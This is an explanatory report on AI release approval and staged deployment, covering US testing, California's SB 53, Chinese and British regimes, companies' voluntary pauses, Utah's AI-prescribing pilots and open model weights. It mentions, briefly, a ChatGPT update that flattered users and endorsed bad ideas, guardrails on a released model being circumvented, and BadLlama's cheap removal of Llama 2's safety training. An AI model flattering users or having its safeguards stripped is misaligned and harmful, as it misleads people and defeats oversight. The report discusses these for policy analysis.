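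There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass published ones. That reason doesn't apply to deadlines, grounds for refusal or a right of appeal, and their absence leaves room for the political abuse that Castro feared. Conner, who opposes the administration, describes a hypothetical government that gives one political party early access to a new model and denies it to the other. The James Madison Institute, which is on the other side of politics, has a similar fear, that a government able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions on what its models may output.

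### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. No official has to read the report before the model is released, and none can block the release.

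*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a joint report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, presents the law as a way to deal with a problem much like the Collingridge dilemma, because it produces evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but makes them publish evidence that the government can check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report's contributors know the subject well but aren't all disinterested, since one now works for Anthropic and another for the state office that receives the incident reports.

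The law may be most useful for making some company promises enforceable. California can fine a developer with annual revenue above $500 million for breaking its own published framework, even though the developer chose what to put in it. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. A developer can also amend a promise it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes its reasons.

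Congress has not passed a law of this kind. The Center for American Progress cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with frontier AI. It wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model if the administration discloses the decision and the company can challenge it in court.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported in October that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under Anthropic's version, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

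The most important choice in such a law could be who has to prove what, because tests of frontier models often leave the risk uncertain. Suppose that after testing, experts think there is a 5% chance that a model would enable a catastrophe. The model stays off the market if the developer has to show that the chance is below 1%, but the same evidence lets it go on sale if the government has to show that a catastrophe is imminent. Drug companies have to prove their case, whereas Anthropic's bill would put the burden of proof on the government.

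### China and the United Kingdom

China has required checks before release since 2023. Under its interim measures on generative AI, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Carvao notes that this system is closely tied to censorship and state supervision, while the American tests are mainly about cybersecurity and national security. A chatbot could therefore pass a Chinese review by avoiding forbidden political subjects, and a hospital could not conclude from this that the chatbot's medical advice is reliable. China's system is the clearest existing example of a government veto over AI releases, and it shows that such a veto improves safety only if the government uses it for that purpose.

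Britain relies on developers' cooperation. It set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and the US, Japan and Canada soon set up their own. The British institute tests frontier models that companies agree to share. It is a research body, not a regulator, so it can warn a company about a dangerous model but can't forbid its release.

### What have companies promised?

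Companies can hold a model back even when no law requires it. On November 30, 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three such steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

- Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. It wants to use the time to improve security and alignment.
- It has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
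- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

The third step is the most unusual because it applies to use inside the company. METR objected to checks at release on the grounds that a model can be dangerous before then. Two weeks gives Anthropic's staff time to examine a model before relying on it to help build the next one, although testing whether it is hiding something could easily take longer.

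The training delay may not slow AI down much. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's 42-day minimum. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix a security weakness that a thief would otherwise have found. The estimate doesn't cover the pause on releases, which has no end date.

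Anthropic alone decides when its filters are good enough to end that pause. It has changed such commitments before. In February 2026 it dropped its promises to pause unilaterally if safety required it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited that decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's main charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

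The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement also came out 12 days before Amodei's announcement, so it doesn't cover the new steps. But it identifies a weakness in any voluntary pause, since the company can end it when it becomes expensive. If Anthropic put the 14-day wait into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could at least fine it for skipping the wait.

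A promise that binds every developer would be easier to keep, because no developer would fall behind the others by keeping it. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the companies would raise the limits over time. This resembles approval regulation, with an agreement among the companies in place of a law.

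They would need a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model might give it one in four, for a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is precise, takes little computation, and has tended to fall as models have become more capable.

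Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Another problem is that perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how willing they are to help someone make a weapon. Carpenter and Ezell considered this problem perhaps the most important for approval.

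### Who can refuse a release?

As of December 2026, the main requirements are as follows.

| Who must show something | What they must show | To whom | When | Who can refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU providers of hiring, credit or benefits software | That the system meets the AI Act | Themselves; authorities on request | Before sale, from December 2, 2027 | Nobody in advance; an authority can order withdrawal later |
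| EU providers of biometric systems | The same | A notified body or public authority, unless self-assessment is allowed | Before sale, from December 2, 2027 | The outside assessor, if there is one |
| EU makers of medical devices and similar products | That the product meets its own safety law and the AI Act | Often a notified body | Before sale; the AI Act's part from August 2, 2028 | The notified body, where the product law requires one |
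| Providers of the largest general-purpose models in the EU | That they have evaluated the model and reduced serious risks | The AI Office | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Nobody in advance; the Commission can restrict or recall the model later |
| Frontier developers in the US | The model itself, for government tests | Federal officials | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Officially nobody; in practice, the administration |
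| Large frontier developers under SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The public | By the time of release, since January 2026 | Nobody |
| Providers of public generative AI services in China | A security assessment and an algorithm filing | The internet regulator | Before release, for services that could influence public opinion | The government |
| Frontier developers working with the UK's institute | Whatever they agree to share | The AI Security Institute | By agreement | Only the developer |
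| Anthropic, under its own promise | That its misuse filters have improved | Itself | Before general release of a new frontier model | Anthropic |

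## How does staged deployment work, and when does it fail?

Most rules on AI treat release as a single yes-or-no decision. Staged deployment splits it into several smaller ones, so a provider can begin before it has all the evidence without exposing everyone to the risk. A hospital could introduce skin-cancer software in four steps:

1. It limits exposure. One clinic uses the software, and a dermatologist also reads every image.
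2. Before starting, it writes down what would justify going further and what would make it stop. For example, it might expand if the software catches at least 59 of the next 60 melanomas, and stop if it misses three.
3. It monitors the results, including cases where nobody has complained.
4. It then widens use, stays where it is, or withdraws the software.

The second step is easy to skip. After months of work, the staff will want to expand the deployment, and a condition they wrote beforehand makes a bad result harder to explain away.

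Staged deployment assumes that some evidence comes only from use. Laboratory tests can measure how well diagnostic software reads photographs of skin, but not how a tired dermatologist treats its answers after it has been right 200 times in a row. If tests could reveal everything, a hospital should finish testing and then switch the software on everywhere.

### Utah's acne pilot

On October 5, 2026 a company called Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the process. An adult patient gives informed consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles with her phone. In 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Physicians' oversight loosens in three stages:

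1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to about 500 more patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

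To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If a severe adverse event occurs, Nolla must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state can end the pilot at any time.

Choosing acne also limits the harm. The AI can prescribe only treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, a pill that can cause severe birth defects, or treat anyone who is pregnant.

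### What can 500 patients show?

By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would put the error rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. A full 500 without one in the second stage would put it below about 0.6%.

| Patients with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors at that rate among 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |

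Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. If none contained a serious error, those tests are much stronger statistical evidence than the pilot can provide. But live patients photograph themselves in bad light, forget to mention other medicines, or don't yet know they are pregnant. Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common problems of this kind, but not rare ones.

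How often the physicians step in is a better measure of the AI's errors than how many patients are harmed. In the first stage, the physicians should correct the AI's mistakes before they reach anyone, so 100 unharmed patients would show only that the AI and two physicians are safe together. The 95% target is a reasonable check because an AI with a long-run agreement rate of only 90% would have about a 6% chance of matching the physicians in at least 95 of 100 cases.

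Because physicians also disagree with each other, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to compare the AI's disagreements with physicians to those among physicians. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the AI was right, because it could make the same mistakes as the physicians.

A rare error could go unnoticed for longer in the third stage. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are seriously wrong. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. After six months the chance is about 96%, but by then 30 patients have had a seriously wrong prescription. Some of them would probably report side effects before then.

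Slow harms could get through every stage, and the first two stages together can last as little as 12 weeks. One of the permitted drugs, clindamycin, is an antibiotic, and overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that can spread to people who never used the app. Doctors can write rules against resistance because they have long experience with it, but they can't do that for a slow harm nobody has seen before.

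### Lessons from an earlier pilot

Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. About three months after the tool went live, a physician or other licensed practitioner was still authorising every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefits, because the state had left most measurement of benefits for later stages.

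The state has since tightened the conditions for moving to the next stage. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, a group might have had only 30 renewals. Even if none of them had a serious error, the true error rate could be as high as 10%, compared with 1.2% after 250 renewals without one. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms.

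Doctors still objected to the pilot despite its clean safety record. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it and recommended suspending the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state defended its safeguards the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state now discusses proposals with a working group from the board, and KSL reports that board members helped develop the acne pilot.

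### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it worked with universities to study misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

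OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That was only mildly reassuring, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see what they did with it. The company also had little control over the pace of release. In August, two Brown University researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own version of the full model, which took about $50,000 worth of computing to train.

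In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and admitted users from a waiting list, so it could now watch how people used the model and cut off their access. In 2022 it reported that it had worried mainly about political disinformation, but had also found people using GPT-3 for purposes such as advertising dubious medical products. This is good evidence that some problems become visible only in use.

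OpenAI made this into a general policy, which it calls iterative deployment. It argues that releasing gradually more capable models lets it learn from each one and gives society time to adapt, whereas a single powerful model released after years of secrecy would come as a shock. That is plausible, but releasing models in series doesn't mean releasing each one in stages. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 as a "research preview" and had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. It didn't have to meet any condition before access expanded from the first thousand users to the rest.

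OpenAI first tested an April 2025 update to ChatGPT on a small share of users. Those users liked it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it to everyone, found that it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The withdrawal worked well, but the trial had failed to catch the problem because it relied on users' approval, and people tend to approve of flattery.

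### Who got Claude Mythos first?

In April 2026 Anthropic staged a release by choosing who could use the model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to fix flaws in their software before attackers got a similar tool. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

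By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including ones in power, water and healthcare, and reported that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and fixing the flaws. This limits the value of a head start, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

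Anthropic also wrote on June 2 that general release would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with guardrails against use in risky areas such as cybersecurity (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, 2026). The two announcements may be consistent, because blocking a whole subject is easier than separating its harmful uses from its helpful ones. But another company soon got around the guardrails, and the export controls on Fable 5 followed within three days of its release.

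The limited release gave defenders several extra months. The wider release was less successful, and only Anthropic had decided that its condition was met. Anthropic still stages access to these abilities. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers.

### Cruise and the Californian permits

California requires a separate permit for each stage of introducing driverless cars. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then offers them to the public. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants these permits, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the cars may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet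 at the DMV's request.

On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, but let it keep testing with a human driver in the car. The DMV judged that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

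According to the DMV, the collision video that Cruise first showed officials ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had played the full video over a poor internet connection and hadn't mentioned the dragging. The firm found no proof of a plan to deceive, but it criticised the company's "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash and paid a $500,000 fine.

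Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct their software. Restoring trust was harder, because a regulator who learns that a company left the worst part of a crash out of one report has reason to doubt its others. Cruise's chief executive resigned that November. General Motors stopped funding the driverless taxis a year later, after spending more than $10 billion, though it blamed cost and competition. Waymo kept its permits and expanded, so the damage was mostly limited to Cruise.

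### When does staging work?

Staged deployment works best when harm shows early, stays small and can be reversed. A rash from a skin cream meets all three conditions, because the patient notices it within days, nobody else gets it, and she can stop using the cream. A teenager's attachment to a chatbot may take months to become dangerous. The harm from an engineered virus wouldn't stay small, since one early user could start an epidemic.

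Whether people can reverse a step also depends on what else they have changed. A hospital that dismisses its second readers once the software has done well can't easily go back to having two people check every image. A hospital should keep its second readers until it is confident it won't need them, even though this postpones the savings.

Staged deployment also needs honest reports and someone with the power to act on them. Utah checks the key figures that companies send it and uses outside auditors, which is safer than relying on the companies alone. Officials must also be able, in practice, to use their legal power to withdraw a system. If thousands of patients depended on Doctronic to renew their prescriptions, officials might hesitate to shut it down, so they need a plan for who would renew them instead.

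Finally, people harmed during staged deployment need compensation. Otherwise, a few early users would bear the losses while everyone who comes later benefits from what was learned. California requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service. Companies in Utah's clinical pilots must also carry insurance or set aside their own money to cover claims.

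### Are early users unpaid test subjects?

Many people object that staged deployment experiments on the public. In a clinical trial, an independent committee has to approve the study, researchers explain the risks and alternatives, and participants can leave at any time. A person who opens a chatbot has usually agreed to terms of service that she hasn't read, and may not know that the company is testing a new version on her.

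Nolla's patients get some of the protections that trial participants have. They give informed consent, and they can message a physician at no extra cost. But they pay $4.99 a month, whereas people in drug trials usually get the treatment free. They may be better off on compensation for injuries, because US federal rules don't generally require trial sponsors to compensate injured participants.

The pedestrian in San Francisco hadn't agreed to take part in the deployment. The city's fire chief had objected to expanding the driverless services, but the state made the decision.

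A provider can answer that somebody always has to be first. Without stages, everybody becomes an early user at once, so staging reduces the number of people who face the unknown risk. This is a good reason to prefer staging to immediate general release, but it doesn't settle what the provider owes the people who go first, or whether they should face the risk at all.

American rules allow some emergency medicine trials on unconscious patients, who can't consent, provided that researchers first consult the community and publish their plans, and an independent committee monitors the results. A city could ask for the same safeguards before driverless cars arrive. Individual pedestrians still wouldn't have consented, but they would at least know about the trial and have had a chance to object.

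Trials also produce knowledge that other people can use. If a company keeps the results of a staged release to itself, the public shares the risk without learning from the results. Utah expects companies to publish quarterly reports that include how often physicians disagreed with the AI. But the acne pilot's conditions for advancing compare the AI's decisions with physicians' decisions, not its patients' skin with that of people who saw a dermatologist. A proper trial could compare the two groups' skin, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides list a clinical-trial framework among the models the state is considering for the long term.

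### Why can't anyone recall published weights?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the file to a computer the developer doesn't control, and deleting the original has no effect on the copies. The developer can publish a safer version, but can't make anyone switch to it. It also can't see how people use the copies, so it loses much of the evidence it would use to decide whether to stop the rollout.

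Safeguards inside the model don't solve this, because users can train them away. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. When a company runs the model on its own servers, users can't alter it without permission, and the company can add filters that check each request and answer.

Developers who share a model's weights can't easily limit access to a chosen group either. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Anthropic gave more than 200 organisations access to Mythos Preview with less risk of a leak because they used the model through an online service and never received its weights.

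There are good reasons to publish the weights of models that couldn't do catastrophic harm. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it if the provider goes bankrupt or a government restricts access, as happened with Fable 5. Outside researchers can also study the model closely.

A developer can still stage the release by running the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. But ordinary use on those servers won't show what people could do after removing the safeguards, so the developer has to test that itself. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, tested it, and judged the risk low enough to release the models. If that judgment had been wrong, OpenAI could have warned people but couldn't have recalled the weights.
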